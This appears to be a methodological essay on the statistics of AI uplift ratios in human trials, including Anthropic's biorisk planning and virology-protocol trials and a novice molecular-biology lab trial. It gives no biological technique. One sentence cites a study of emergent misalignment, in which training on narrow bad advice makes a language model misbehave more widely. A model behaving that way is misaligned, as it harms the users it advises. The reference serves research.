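Over many repetitions, *e* averages zero because the errors cancel. But *e*² is never negative, and its average is the variance of the relative error, which is the square of the CV. So

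average uplift ratio ≈ true ratio × (1 + CV²).

In the running example CV² is 0.064, so the ratio is on average about 6% too high, at 2.55 instead of 2.4. The formula slightly understates the bias, because for normal errors the next term, 3CV⁴, adds another 1.2%. At a CV of 0.5 that term is nearly as large as the first, and the approximation is no longer useful. Noise in the AI mean adds no bias when the arms consist of different people, because errors in the numerator push the ratio up and down by equal amounts.

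CV² is inversely proportional to the size of the control arm, so the bias is about 13% with five controls, 3% with 20 and 0.6% with 100. *A Consistent and Differentiable L_p Canonical Calibration Error Estimator* (Popordanoska, Sayer and Blaschko, 2022) proves a similar result for a ratio used to measure whether a classifier's stated probabilities are accurate. It proves that the ratio's bias is also inversely proportional to the sample size, and that a correction can make it inversely proportional to the square of the sample size.

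Dividing every reported uplift by 1 + CV² is one possible correction, but Franz notes that such corrections do not seem to perform much better in practice than the plain ratio. The running example suggests why. The bias is 0.15 and the standard error of the ratio is about 0.66, so removing the bias leaves nearly all of the uncertainty. The correction also relies on the same noisy control mean. If that mean is one standard error too high, the ratio is 1.92, which is already too low, and the correction lowers it further to 1.84.

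The bias matters more when researchers average the ratios from many small studies. Averaging 20 repetitions of the running example would cut the standard error to about 0.15 but leave the bias unchanged, making the bias about as large as the standard error. With hundreds of repetitions, the average would settle at nearly 2.6, with a narrow confidence interval around the wrong value. Pooling the scores from the 20 repetitions and dividing once would reduce the bias to 0.3%, because the pooled control mean would be based on 20 times as many people. Averaging the log ratios would reduce it less, to a little under 3%.

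### Averaging ratios or dividing averages

Researchers face the same choice when one study includes several tasks. Suppose the control arm averages 4, 20 and 50 points on three tasks, and the AI arm averages 12, 30 and 55. The uplift ratios are 3, 1.5 and 1.1. There are at least three reasonable ways to combine them:

- The mean of the ratios is (3 + 1.5 + 1.1) ÷ 3 = 1.87.
- The geometric mean, which is the cube root of 3 × 1.5 × 1.1, is 1.70. Averaging the log ratios and converting back gives the same answer.
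- The ratio of the totals is 97 ÷ 74 = 1.31. Dividing the average AI score by the average control score gives the same answer.

The same data could defensibly be reported as "AI raised performance by 87%" or "AI raised performance by 31%." The figures differ because the mean of the ratios weights the three tasks equally, while the ratio of the totals is an average of the same ratios weighted by control score. That gives the first task 5% of the weight and the third 68%.

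The ratio of the totals measures how much AI would multiply the points people earn across the whole set. It is the right measure if a point is worth the same on every task, but it is arbitrary if the points are. Scoring the third task out of 10 instead of 100 would change its averages to 5 and 5.5 and raise the ratio of the totals from 1.31 to 1.64, although nobody's performance had changed. The other two summaries would stay the same.

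The mean of the ratios gives the expected multiplier for a task picked at random from the three, but it can make each condition look better than the other. If there are two tasks, and AI doubles the score on one and halves it on the other, the mean of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, so AI appears to help by 25%. Dividing the control scores by the AI scores also gives 0.5 and 2, so working without AI appears to help by 25% as well. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions because it measures the typical proportional change, in which a doubling and a halving cancel out.

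A noisy baseline also distorts the three summaries by different amounts. Suppose the control mean on the first task should be 4 but is off by 2 points.

| Summary | Control mean of 4 | Control mean of 2 | Control mean of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the ratios | 1.87 | 2.87 | 1.53 |
| Geometric mean | 1.70 | 2.15 | 1.49 |
| Ratio of the totals | 1.31 | 1.35 | 1.28 |

A 2-point error on one task can move the mean of the ratios by a full unit, while the ratio of the totals hardly changes. If each control mean has a standard error of 2 points, the first task's denominator has a coefficient of variation (CV) of 0.5, in the range where ratios become unreliable. The total of 74 has a CV of under 0.05.

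Averaging one ratio per participant has the same weakness as the percentage changes that Vickers tested, because every denominator is a single person's noisy score. Recruiting more people leaves each of those scores as noisy as before, but it makes the denominator less noisy when a researcher divides one group average by the other. Franz finds that averaging individual ratios as if they were ordinary measurements is common in psychology and neuroscience, but suits only data in which the numerator varies more when the denominator is larger. An AI system that multiplied everyone's score by roughly the same factor might produce such data, but one that added roughly the same number of points to everyone's score would not.

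For most uplift studies, dividing the averages is therefore the safer default. The geometric mean is an alternative when tasks have unrelated scoring scales and no control score is close to zero. The mean of the ratios is hard to recommend unless someone needs the average multiplier itself.

### Anthropic's planning trials

Anthropic calculates uplift by dividing the average score of a group that used a model by the control group's average. In its bioweapons-acquisition planning trial for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic reports average scores of 25% ± 13% for the control group, 63% ± 13% with Opus 4 and 42% ± 11% with Sonnet 4. Dividing these rounded averages gives ratios of 2.52 and 1.68, which match the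 published 2.53 and 1.70 except for rounding.

The system card does not define the "±", which could be a standard deviation, a standard error or half the width of a 95% confidence interval. How noisy the baseline is depends heavily on which one it is. The table shows what each reading implies for a control group of nine, the middle of the stated range of 8 to 10 people.

| Meaning of ± 13 | Standard error of the control mean | Opus 4 ratio if the control mean were one standard error lower | If it were one standard error higher | Approximate bias |
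|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 4.3 points | 3.05 | 2.15 | 3% |
| Half of a 95% interval | 5.6 points | 3.25 | 2.06 | 5% |
| Standard error | 13 points | 5.25 | 1.66 | 27% |

The last reading is unlikely. A standard error of 13 with nine people requires a standard deviation of 39, and scores between 0 and 100 with a mean of 25 cannot have a standard deviation much above 43, so nearly everyone would have had to score close to 0 or 100. This assumes a scale from 0 to 100, which Anthropic has not confirmed. Ho and Berg (2025) complain in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that neither the rubric nor the range of possible scores is public, and point out that a fivefold uplift over a 25% baseline would mean a score of 125%.

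On either of the other two readings, the claim that Opus 4 helped is fairly secure, because the 38-point gap is several times its standard error. The size of the ratio is much less certain. Ordinary chance variation in the control group could have changed it from 2.5 to 2.1 or 3.2, a range that includes 2.8, which Anthropic regarded as the limit of acceptable risk. As in the running example, most of the uncertainty in the ratio comes from the control group.

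The ratios for Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 also share a denominator. If the nine controls happened to be weak, both ratios are too high by the same percentage, so the two results do not confirm each other as two separate trials would.

Anthropic's later trials used different tasks and participants with more expertise, which makes their ratios hard to compare with 2.53. In the Claude Opus 4.5 trial, people with PhD-level expertise wrote a virology protocol. Anthropic reports the average scores with AI and the uplift ratios, and dividing the scores by the ratios gives the control means.

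| Model | Score with AI | Uplift ratio | Implied control mean | Uplift difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 1.32 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 1.82 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 1.97 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

From Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, the score with AI rose by 34% but the uplift ratio rose by only 8%, because the control mean was higher too. Anthropic explains that the later groups had four days and the earlier ones two, so it compared each AI group with its own controls. This was right, because dividing the Opus 4.5 score of 0.668 by the earlier control mean would have given a ratio of 2.44, which would have included the effect of the two extra days. But the control means may also differ partly by chance. If the scores of the 11 controls in the Opus 4.5 trial were as spread out as those in the running example, their mean had a standard error of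 about 0.06, which is nearly as large as the gap between the two control means.

The numerator can also change. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gives the average score with Opus 4.5 as 0.61, not 0.668, without commenting on the change. The same card describes a trial in which 20 molecular biologists with PhDs wrote reports on novel biological workflows, and those with AI scored roughly twice as high as those with only the internet.

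Anthropic repeated the virology protocol trial for Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card appeared in April 2026, with 12 people using the new model, 10 using Opus 4.6 and only 6 in the control group. This is a poor allocation for estimating a ratio. With the means and spread of the running example, the variance of the log ratio is 0.116 with 6 controls and 12 AI users, but would be 0.072 with 12 controls and 6 AI users. The ratio's bias with 6 controls would be about 11%.

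However, Anthropic's main result in that trial is an average, not a ratio. Out of a possible 18 critical failures, protocols averaged 4.3 with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. A small control group cannot distort these averages, because they are calculated without a baseline. But without a baseline, they measure only how well people did with the AI. Measuring how much the AI helped them still requires a comparison with those six controls.

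## Confidence intervals for an uplift ratio

The uplift ratio in the running example is 2.4, but the upper end of its 95% confidence interval ranges from 2.9 to 5.2 across common methods, mainly because they treat noise in the control mean differently. Unless stated otherwise, the intervals below extend 1.96 standard errors to each side, which covers 95% of a normal distribution.

### The delta method, plain and on the log scale

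The plain delta method starts with the estimated ratio, 2.4, and adds and subtracts 1.96 times its approximate standard error, 0.66. This gives an interval from 1.11 to 3.69, which is symmetric around the estimate even though the errors in a ratio are not symmetric.

Even with the same data and method, the interval depends on which arm's mean is the numerator. If a researcher divides the control mean by the AI mean, the ratio is 0.42 and the interval runs from 0.19 to 0.64. Taking reciprocals of those limits gives an interval of 1.56 to 5.19 for the uplift ratio.

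Working with the log ratio removes this inconsistency, because swapping the arms changes only its sign. The log ratio is 0.88 with a standard error of 0.27, so its interval runs from 0.34 to 1.41. Converting back gives an uplift ratio between 1.40 and 4.11. This interval correctly extends further above the estimate of 2.4 than below it. However, it too becomes unreliable when the control mean is close to zero.

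### Fieller's method

E. C. Fieller published a method in 1940, in a paper on standardising insulin, that involves no division. It tests one candidate ratio at a time. Call the candidate *ρ*. If *ρ* is the true ratio, then the AI mean should equal *ρ* times the control mean, apart from chance, so the quantity

*A* − *ρC*

should be close to zero. This is a difference between two normally distributed quantities, so it is normally distributed too, however noisy the control mean is. When the arms consist of different people, its variance is the variance of *A* plus *ρ*² times the variance of *C*. Dividing by the standard error gives the test statistic:

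*T* = (*A* − *ρC*) ÷ √[(standard error of *A*)² + *ρ*² × (standard error of *C*)²].

The Fieller interval contains every *ρ* for which *T* lies between −1.96 and 1.96. In the running example, a candidate of 2 gives a difference of 60 − 50 = 10 with a standard error of 14.1, so *T* is 0.71 and the interval includes 2. A candidate of 6 gives a difference of −90 with a standard error of 38.5, so *T* is −2.34 and the interval excludes 6. The endpoints are the values where *T* is exactly ±1.96, and solving a quadratic equation gives 1.50 and 4.86.

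When the candidate ratio is 1, *T* is the uplift difference divided by its standard error. The Fieller interval therefore excludes 1 exactly when the difference between the arms is significant in the ordinary test, so analyzing the ratio and analyzing the difference cannot lead to conflicting conclusions about whether the AI had an effect.

The multiplier of 1.96 assumes that the standard errors are known. With two arms of ten people each and equal spread, the *t* distribution with 18 degrees of freedom gives a multiplier of 2.10, which widens the interval to 1.46–5.23. If the spreads differ, this adjustment is only approximate. Franz refers readers to Lee and Lin (2004), among others, for that case.

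The next table compares the methods by coverage, which is how often their intervals would contain the true ratio if the study were repeated many times. The calculations assume true means of 60 and 25, normally distributed errors and known standard errors. The method in the first row treats the control mean as exact.

| Method | 95% interval | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Control mean treated as known | 1.90 to 2.90 | 55% |
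| Plain delta method | 1.11 to 3.69 | 93% |
| Delta method on the log scale | 1.40 to 4.11 | 96% |
| Fieller | 1.50 to 4.86 | 95% |

The plain delta method's intervals contain the true ratio close to 95% of the time, but almost all those that miss lie below it. When the control mean is too high by chance, the estimated ratio is low and its interval is short. A reader who relies on the upper limit to rule out a large uplift would be wrong about 7% of the time, not the 2.5% that a 95% interval suggests. Fieller's intervals miss equally often above and below the true ratio.

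### When the interval has no upper limit

As *ρ* gets very large, the AI mean has almost no effect on *T*, which approaches minus the control mean divided by its standard error. This limit is −3.95 in the running example, so the test rejects very large ratios. If the control mean is less than 1.96 standard errors above zero, *T* stays above −1.96 and the test rejects no large ratio. The table shows what happens as the control mean falls while the AI mean stays at 60 and both standard errors stay at 6.3.

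| Control mean | Uplift ratio | Delta method on the log scale | Fieller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.4 | 1.40 to 4.11 | 1.50 to 4.86 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 1.56 to 5.77 | 1.75 to 7.99 |
| 15 | 4.0 | 1.71 to 9.38 | 2.09 to 23.1 |
| 13 | 4.6 | 1.74 to 12.2 | 2.26 to 99.5 |
| 12 | 5.0 | 1.74 to 14.3 | At least 2.4, no upper limit |

*A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) treats Fieller's method as a problem in geometry, which makes the last row less mysterious. Plot the control mean on the horizontal axis and the AI mean on the vertical axis, and draw a circle around the result with a radius of 1.96 standard errors, or 12.4 points. (If the two standard errors differ, the circle becomes an ellipse.) Any line from the origin has a slope equal to some uplift ratio, and the two lines that just touch the circle have slopes equal to the Fieller limits. With a control mean of 25, the circle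 lies well to the right of the vertical axis. With a control mean of 12, it crosses the axis, so the steeper line has tipped past vertical and no slope is too steep. (Strictly, the set then also includes ratios below −151, which are impossible for scores that cannot be negative.)

"At least 2.4, no upper limit" is an informative result. It puts the AI arm's true mean at no less than 2.4 times the control arm's, so people without AI scored at most 42% as much as people with it, and possibly close to zero. The uplift difference is also well measured in this case, at 48 points with an interval from about 30 to 66. But the data cannot distinguish a fivefold uplift from a fiftyfold one, because that depends on whether the true control mean is 12 or 1.2.

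The missing upper limit is not evidence that the AI is powerful. If the AI arm had averaged only 14, against 12 for the controls, the Fieller set would contain every ratio from 0.13 upward, which includes both no effect and a large harmful effect. If both means are low enough, say 9 and 7, the set includes every ratio.

Very small samples can produce nearly useless confidence limits even when the denominator looks well above zero. Franz recalculated a published ratio of two electrical measurements from three retinal cells. The ratio was 1.88, with limits of −1.88 and 5.64 by the delta method and −0.02 and 498.75 by Fieller's method. The denominator was 4.34 standard errors above zero, but the *t* multiplier for three cells is 4.30, so the denominator was only just significantly different from zero.

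Fieller's method assumes that the two means are normally distributed. Averages are often close to normal even when individual scores are not, but this is less reliable with ten people scored on a rubric that starts at 0. A control arm that averages 12 with a standard deviation of 20 must have many scores near zero and one or two high ones. If the sample happens to miss the high scorers, both the mean and the standard deviation will be too low. The study then overestimates the ratio and makes it look more precise than it is.

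### Why a method that always gives finite limits can fail

An interval without an upper limit is awkward to publish, and many methods never produce one, but this lowers their coverage. Gleser and Hwang (1987), in *The Nonexistence of 100(1 − α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter*, proved that in a broad class of problems no interval can have both a positive level of confidence and a finite expected length. Their result covers most regressions in which the predictor is measured with error. It also applies to a ratio with a noisy denominator, because the ratio is the slope of a line through the origin and the denominator is the predictor.

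The reason is that as the true control mean shrinks towards zero, the true ratio grows without limit while the data barely change. With a true AI mean of 60 and a standard error of 6.3, a study's data look practically the same whether the true control mean is 0.1 or 0.01, but the true ratio is 600 in one case and 6,000 in the other. A method that always gives a finite upper limit will give much the same limits in both cases. However large those limits usually are, a small enough control mean puts the true ratio above nearly all of them, so the interval almost always misses it.

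The plain delta method's 95% interval covers the true ratio about 89% of the time when the control mean's coefficient of variation (CV) is 0.5. Coverage falls to about 82% at a CV of 1 and about 34% at a CV of 10, and it keeps falling towards zero as the CV grows further.

The confidence level here is the lowest coverage over all possible true values, as defined by Huwang (1996) in *Asymptotically honest confidence sets for structural errors-in-variables models*. That paper notes that earlier methods for one errors-in-variables regression problem had a confidence level of zero at any sample size. A larger study does not solve this problem. Hwang and Liu (1992), in *Existence and nonexistence theorems of finite diameter sequential confidence regions*, point out that finite intervals can have good coverage as the sample grows without limit and still have a minimum coverage of zero at every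 fixed sample size, because the true denominator could always be small enough to make them fail.

If earlier work supports assuming that novices average at least 20 points without AI, the cases in which the delta method fails cannot occur. By Franz's rule of thumb, the delta method is adequate for 95% limits when the control mean's CV is below one third, meaning that the mean is more than three standard errors above zero. The running example meets this condition. But the condition uses the measured CV, so a control mean that is too high by chance can make the delta method appear adequate when it isn't.

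### Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap replaces the normal assumption with resampling. For the running example, a computer would draw ten scores at random from the control arm's ten, putting each score back before the next draw, and do the same for the AI arm. It would calculate the ratio of the two new means, repeat the process a few thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the ratios as the interval. Some versions adjust this interval for bias and skew.

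The bootstrap preserves the shape of the score distribution, which helps with a rubric where many people score near zero. But Franz points out that it can fail for statistics with no finite variance, such as a ratio with a normal denominator. Franz also notes that its confidence limits are finite, so the Gleser–Hwang result applies to it. In Franz's simulations, the standard bootstrap, like the delta method, failed when the denominator was too close to zero.

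Hwang (1995), in *Fieller's Problems and Resampling Techniques*, proposed a different bootstrap, which resamples Fieller's *T* instead of the ratio. Applied to two separate arms, it works as follows:

1. Calculate the ratio from the original data, here 2.4.
2. Resample each arm and calculate *T* from the new means and standard errors, with *ρ* fixed at 2.4.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and find the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the *T*s.
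4. Use those two values instead of −1.96 and 1.96 to decide which candidate ratios stay in the interval.

If the scores are skewed, the cut-offs might be −2.6 and 1.7, which shifts the interval. Hwang's method can also return a set with no upper limit, so the Gleser–Hwang result does not apply to it. For skewed data, the error in Fieller's coverage shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ √*n* and the error in Hwang's in proportion to 1 ÷ *n*, so quadrupling the sample halves Fieller's error and cuts Hwang's to a quarter.

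This advantage depends on having enough people to resample. Franz found that with samples smaller than 15, the intervals from all the bootstrap methods, including Hwang's, contained the true ratio slightly less often than intended. Many uplift trials have about ten people per arm, which is too few to rely confidently on either the normal assumption or the bootstrap.

### Shortcuts that make the interval too narrow

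Franz tested these methods, and two common shortcuts, on simulated samples of 20 and 500 people. Each person had a numerator value and a denominator value, both drawn from normal distributions, and Franz varied how noisy each was. Fieller's method and Hwang's bootstrap always had coverage close to 95%. The delta method and the standard bootstrap were accurate when the denominator was typically significantly different from zero.

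One shortcut treats the denominator as known. A researcher divides every AI participant's score by the control mean, then calculates the average and standard error of the results as if they were ordinary measurements. In the running example, the standard error is 6.3 ÷ 25 = 0.25, and the interval runs from 1.90 to 2.90. This is the narrowest of the intervals, but it covers the true ratio only 55% of the time. With 100 AI users and still ten controls, coverage falls to about 20%, because the interval shrinks while the error in the control mean stays the same. Franz found that this shortcut fails whenever the denominator has a larger CV than the numerator, even if both are small, and advises against it. Researchers make the same mistake if they divide by an average from earlier research without allowing for the error in that average.

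The other shortcut is to average one ratio per person and calculate an interval for that average. This requires the same people to work with and without AI. With 20 people, Franz found the interval accurate if the individual denominators had a CV below about 1. With 500 people, the limit fell to about 0.03, because a larger sample narrows the interval but doesn't reduce the bias. Discarding the most extreme ratios made the results less variable but didn't reduce the bias either. Scores in the running example have a CV of 0.8, which is far above the limit for a large study. For most of the published studies Franz examined, a larger sample would have made the method less accurate.

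### Reporting a ratio only when the denominator is clearly above zero

Some researchers avoid unbounded intervals by omitting the ratio when its denominator is too noisy. For example, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), which studies why training a language model on narrow bad advice makes it misbehave more widely, reports a ratio only if the confidence interval for its denominator excludes zero, as a general convention. At the 95% level, the Fieller interval is bounded under the same condition.

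Franz objects that the rule changes the coverage of the intervals that remain. Fieller's 95% coverage is an average over all studies, including those with unbounded sets. Once a researcher drops the unbounded sets, coverage among the bounded ones can be arbitrarily low. Tsao (1998) found it "not justifiable" to use such intervals only when they are finite, because under some conditions the minimum coverage among the finite intervals is zero.

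How much harm the rule does depends on the true control mean. In this table, the true AI mean is 60, both standard errors are 6.3, and a study reports its ratio only if its observed control mean is above 12.4.

| True control mean | True ratio | Studies that report a ratio | Coverage of the reported Fieller intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.4 | 98% | 96% |
| 5 | 12 | 12% | 80% |
| 2 | 30 | 5% | 50% |

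With a true control mean of 25, the rule does no damage, and coverage even rises slightly because some of the few unbounded sets it removes would have missed the true ratio. With a true mean of 5, only studies that overestimate the control mean by a factor of about 2.5 or more can report anything. An AI mean of 60 then gives a ratio of at most 4.8, when the true ratio is 12. (The lower rows stretch the normal assumption, since scores that average 2 out of 100 could not be this widely spread.)

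The rule still has some merit, because a ratio with a denominator that might be zero is nearly meaningless, and readers tend to remember "5 times" and forget the interval. Fixing the rule in advance also removes the temptation to report only impressive ratios. The rule's main drawback in uplift studies is that it discards the tasks people can hardly do without AI, which are often the tasks where AI matters most. A researcher can avoid this by reporting the uplift difference and the one-sided Fieller limit for those tasks, and by stating how many ratios the rule excluded.

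Franz also mentions a proposal by Tsao and Hwang to vary the stated confidence. They would report 100% confidence for a set that excludes no value, because it must contain the true ratio, and 95% for any other set.

### Intervals with covariate adjustment

Adjusting for an earlier score gives a more precise ratio, and Fieller's approach extends to it with small changes. Zhang, Chu and colleagues, whose regression method predicts every participant's score under both conditions, derive what statisticians call a score interval. (The name refers to a type of statistical test, not to marks on a rubric.) Like Fieller's, it keeps every candidate ratio that a test does not reject. The test statistic is

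*Q* = (*A* − *ρC*)² ÷ [*V* + (*A* − *ρC*)² ÷ *n*],

where *A* and *C* are now the adjusted means, *n* is the total number of participants and *V* is the estimated variance of *A* − *ρC*. This variance includes a term for the correlation between the two adjusted means, which arises because both use predictions for the same people. Without the last term in the denominator, *Q* would be the square of Fieller's *T*. That term makes *Q* smaller, so the interval is always a little wider.

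The cut-off for *Q* is 3.84, the square of 1.96. The extra term hardly matters with hundreds of participants, but with 20 it has the same effect as raising Fieller's multiplier from 1.96 to 2.18. The unadjusted interval in the running example then becomes 1.44 to 5.46. If an earlier test had a correlation of 0.7 with the final scores and adjusting for it left the two means unchanged, the interval would narrow to about 1.63 to 4.41.

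Zhang, Chu and colleagues give a closed formula for the limits, which here requires the control mean to be more than 2.18 standard errors above zero. Adjustment helps a study meet this condition by reducing the standard error of the control mean, but it cannot solve the problem of a true control mean that is near zero.

The simulations tested differences in success rates rather than ratios, so they support the ratio interval only indirectly. In simulated trials of 80 and 326 people, the score test gave fewer false positives than the usual test based on an estimate and its standard error. In one of the trials with 326 people, the usual test could adjust for two earlier measurements before its false positive rate rose noticeably, and the score test could adjust for three. Even with 500 or 1,000 people, both tests gave too many false positives as the number of measurements approached ten. A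 trial with 20 participants should probably adjust for only one strong predictor.

### Bayesian intervals and their priors

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution representing the researcher's beliefs about the true means before seeing the data. Combining the prior with the data gives an updated distribution for the ratio, and a 95% interval contains 95% of that distribution's probability. Franz leaves these methods out of the comparison because they define an interval differently. Their 95% is the degree of belief that this particular ratio lies in the interval, whereas coverage is how often a method's intervals would contain the true ratio over repeated studies.

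Bayesian intervals for a ratio normally have finite limits, even when Fieller's interval has none. The extra information comes from the prior, which must specify how likely very small control means are. The table gives approximate upper limits for the uplift ratio under three priors for the true control mean, with an AI mean of 60 and standard errors of 6.3 as before.

| Prior belief about the true control mean | Upper limit if the control arm averages 25 | Upper limit if it averages 12 |
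|---|---|---|
| Near 25, with a standard deviation of 8 | 4.1 | 8.4 |
| Equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 | 4.9 | 34 |
| Equally likely to be of any order of magnitude from 0.1 to 100 | 6.5 | 440 |

When the control arm averages 25, the three upper limits differ moderately, and the one from the evenly spread prior matches Fieller's. When the control arm averages 12, they range from 8 to 440. The limit of 440 depends almost entirely on where the researcher cuts off the prior. Extending the prior down to 0.01 would raise that limit to about 4,100.

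The same dependence can be useful if good evidence supports the prior. If several earlier trials found that similar people averaged about 25 on similar tasks without AI, then a new control mean of 12 from ten people is probably too low, and an analysis that ignores this will overstate the uplift. A prior taken from easier tasks or more skilled participants would make the baseline look too high and hide a real uplift. Because the choice of prior can change the upper limit by a factor of 50, a paper that reports a Bayesian uplift ratio with a weak control arm needs to state the prior next to the ratio, along with the interval that other reasonable priors would give.

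## When almost nobody succeeds without AI

Some studies record only whether each participant succeeded, so a hard task can leave the control arm with few or no successes. Statisticians call this a floor effect. When most results are at the lowest possible value, the outcome cannot distinguish people who nearly completed the task from people who never started. The control arm's few successes are also the denominator in an uplift ratio.

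The noise in the denominator depends mainly on the number of successes, not the number of participants. If *k* controls succeed and their success rate is *c*, the coefficient of variation (CV) of that rate is

CV = √[(1 − *c*) ÷ *k*], or about 1 ÷ √*k* when success is rare.

A control arm of 100 people with four successes has a CV of 0.49, about twice the 0.25 for the ten rubric scores in the running example. The arm would need about 15 successes to match that 0.25.

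In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 4 of 77 people in the AI arm and 5 of 76 controls completed the core tasks. The next table shows what the trial would have reported with different numbers of successes among the controls.

| Control successes | Uplift difference (percentage points) | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5.2 | Undefined |
| 1 | +3.9 | 3.95 |
| 2 | +2.6 | 1.97 |
| 3 | +1.2 | 1.32 |
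| 4 | −0.1 | 0.99 |
| 5 | −1.4 | 0.79 |
| 6 | −2.7 | 0.66 |

Each extra control success lowers the difference by 1.3 points, but the first few sharply reduce the ratio. With two fewer control successes, the trial's reported uplift would have been 1.32 instead of 0.79.

### Repairing a zero count

Suppose that ten people in each arm attempt a task, and six succeed with AI and none without it. The ratio of success rates is undefined because the baseline rate is zero. A common fix adds 0.5 to the number of successes and the number of failures in each arm. The success rates become 6.5 ÷ 11 and 0.5 ÷ 11, and the ratio is 13, but this result depends on the constant 0.5, which does not come from the data.

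| Method | Uplift ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Add 0.1 to each cell | 61 | 0.13 to about 30,000 |
| Add 0.5 to each cell | 13 | 0.83 to 204 |
| Add 1 to each cell | 7 | 1.01 to 49 |
| Score interval | None | At least 2.0, no upper limit |

(The first three intervals use the delta method on the log scale.)

When six people succeed with AI and none succeed without it, adding a constant to both counts avoids dividing by zero. With equal arms, the ratio becomes (6 + constant) ÷ constant, so it depends largely on the constant the researcher chooses. Adding 0.5, the usual choice, also hides a clear effect. The resulting confidence interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, even though all six successes would land in the AI arm only about 0.5% of the time if the AI made no difference.

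The score interval needs no added constant. Like Fieller's method, it tests candidate ratios one at a time, but it calculates the standard error from the success rates implied by each candidate ratio. A count of zero therefore doesn't produce a standard error of zero. Exact intervals work similarly but use binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation. They guarantee at least the stated coverage and are usually wider.

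Adding 0.5 can even create an apparent effect when the two arms differ only in size. If 12 AI users and 6 controls all fail, the adjusted success rates are 0.5 ÷ 13 and 0.5 ÷ 7. Their ratio is 0.54, as if AI nearly halved the chance of success.

A zero count does put an upper limit on the baseline. If each control has a chance *c* of success, all *n* fail with probability (1 − *c*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *c* gives

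upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ *n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n* in larger samples.

When no controls succeed, the upper limit on their true success rate is 26% with ten controls and 3.9% with 76. A paper with this result can report that limit, the lower limit of the ratio, and the uplift difference, which here is 60 points with an interval from about 20 to 83.

### A trial with nine successes

Hong and colleagues ran their trial from June to August 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. The participants were mostly undergraduates. They received objectives but no protocols, worked alone, and could repeat each task as often as they liked. Everyone had four hours of training in using LLMs before the researchers assigned them to an arm. The AI arm used mid-2025 models such as OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. The staff who assessed the results did not know which arm each result came from.

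The primary outcome was success at all three core tasks. The researchers also set a warm-up task and another task outside the core sequence. They counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as not completing the study's tasks.

| Outcome | AI arm | Control arm | Uplift difference (95% interval) | Uplift ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up task | 82% | 78% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
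| First core task | 69% | 55% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Second core task | 16% | 18% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Third core task | 18% | 12% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Further task | 10% | 7% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

As success becomes rarer, the intervals for the difference generally get narrower and those for the ratio get wider. The upper limit of the ratio's interval is 1.4 times the lower limit for the warm-up task and 11 times the lower limit for the primary outcome.

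With five control successes, the choice of method matters much less than with none. The published interval for the ratio, 0.24 to 2.62, is a score interval. The delta method on the log scale gives 0.22 to 2.83, and adding 0.5 to each cell gives a ratio of 0.81 with an interval of 0.24 to 2.70. For the difference, a normal approximation gives about −9 to +6 percentage points, close to the published interval.

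The researchers had planned for far more successes, assuming rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, or about 14 and 31 people, which would have given the trial 90% power. Experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. After seeing how few people had succeeded, but before learning who was in which arm, the researchers replaced their planned test, which relies on a normal approximation, with Fisher's exact test.

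Fisher's test holds the total at nine successes and calculates the probability that random assignment alone would put at least four of them in the AI arm. That probability is 76%, the published *P* value of 0.759. Chance alone would put six or more of the nine in the AI arm, for a ratio of about 2 or more, roughly a quarter of the time. A significant result would have required at least eight of the nine successes in the AI arm, for an observed ratio of at least 7.9.

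Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, acknowledges in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result." It says the completion rate was low because the chances of success at the three tasks multiply. But if success at one task had been unrelated to success at the others, the control arm's rates would have multiplied to 1.2%, or about one person. Five succeeded, so the same people tended to do well at several tasks. The primary outcome therefore depends heavily on how random assignment divided a few capable people.

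### Recovering information from partial progress

One remedy is to record how far people got. Hong and colleagues preregistered an intermediate milestone for each task. On the further task, 18.2% of the AI arm and 9.2% of the control arm reached the milestone, a ratio of 1.97 with an interval from 0.87 to 4.55. But the milestones came late in each task, so many people missed them too. On the third core task, only about 13% of each arm reached the milestone.

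The researchers then divided the four main tasks into smaller steps and found the AI arm ahead at 21 of 22. This is weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reached the fifth step of a task had also passed the first four, so an early lead in one arm tends to carry through the later steps.

Ordinal regression uses the steps without counting each one as separate evidence. It takes the furthest step that each participant reached and assumes that

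odds of getting past a step with AI = *θ* × odds of getting past it without AI,

with the same *θ* for every step of a task. The probability that *θ* exceeded 1, meaning that the AI arm tended to get further, ranged from 81% to 96% across the four tasks.

Recording the step at which each participant stops, rather than only success or failure, can add a lot of information. For small effects, the information in an ordinal comparison is proportional to 1 minus the sum of the cubed shares of participants who stop at each step. With 94% failures and 6% successes, that quantity is 0.17. If participants were spread evenly over six steps, it would be 0.97, which would improve precision about as much as recruiting nearly six times as many people.

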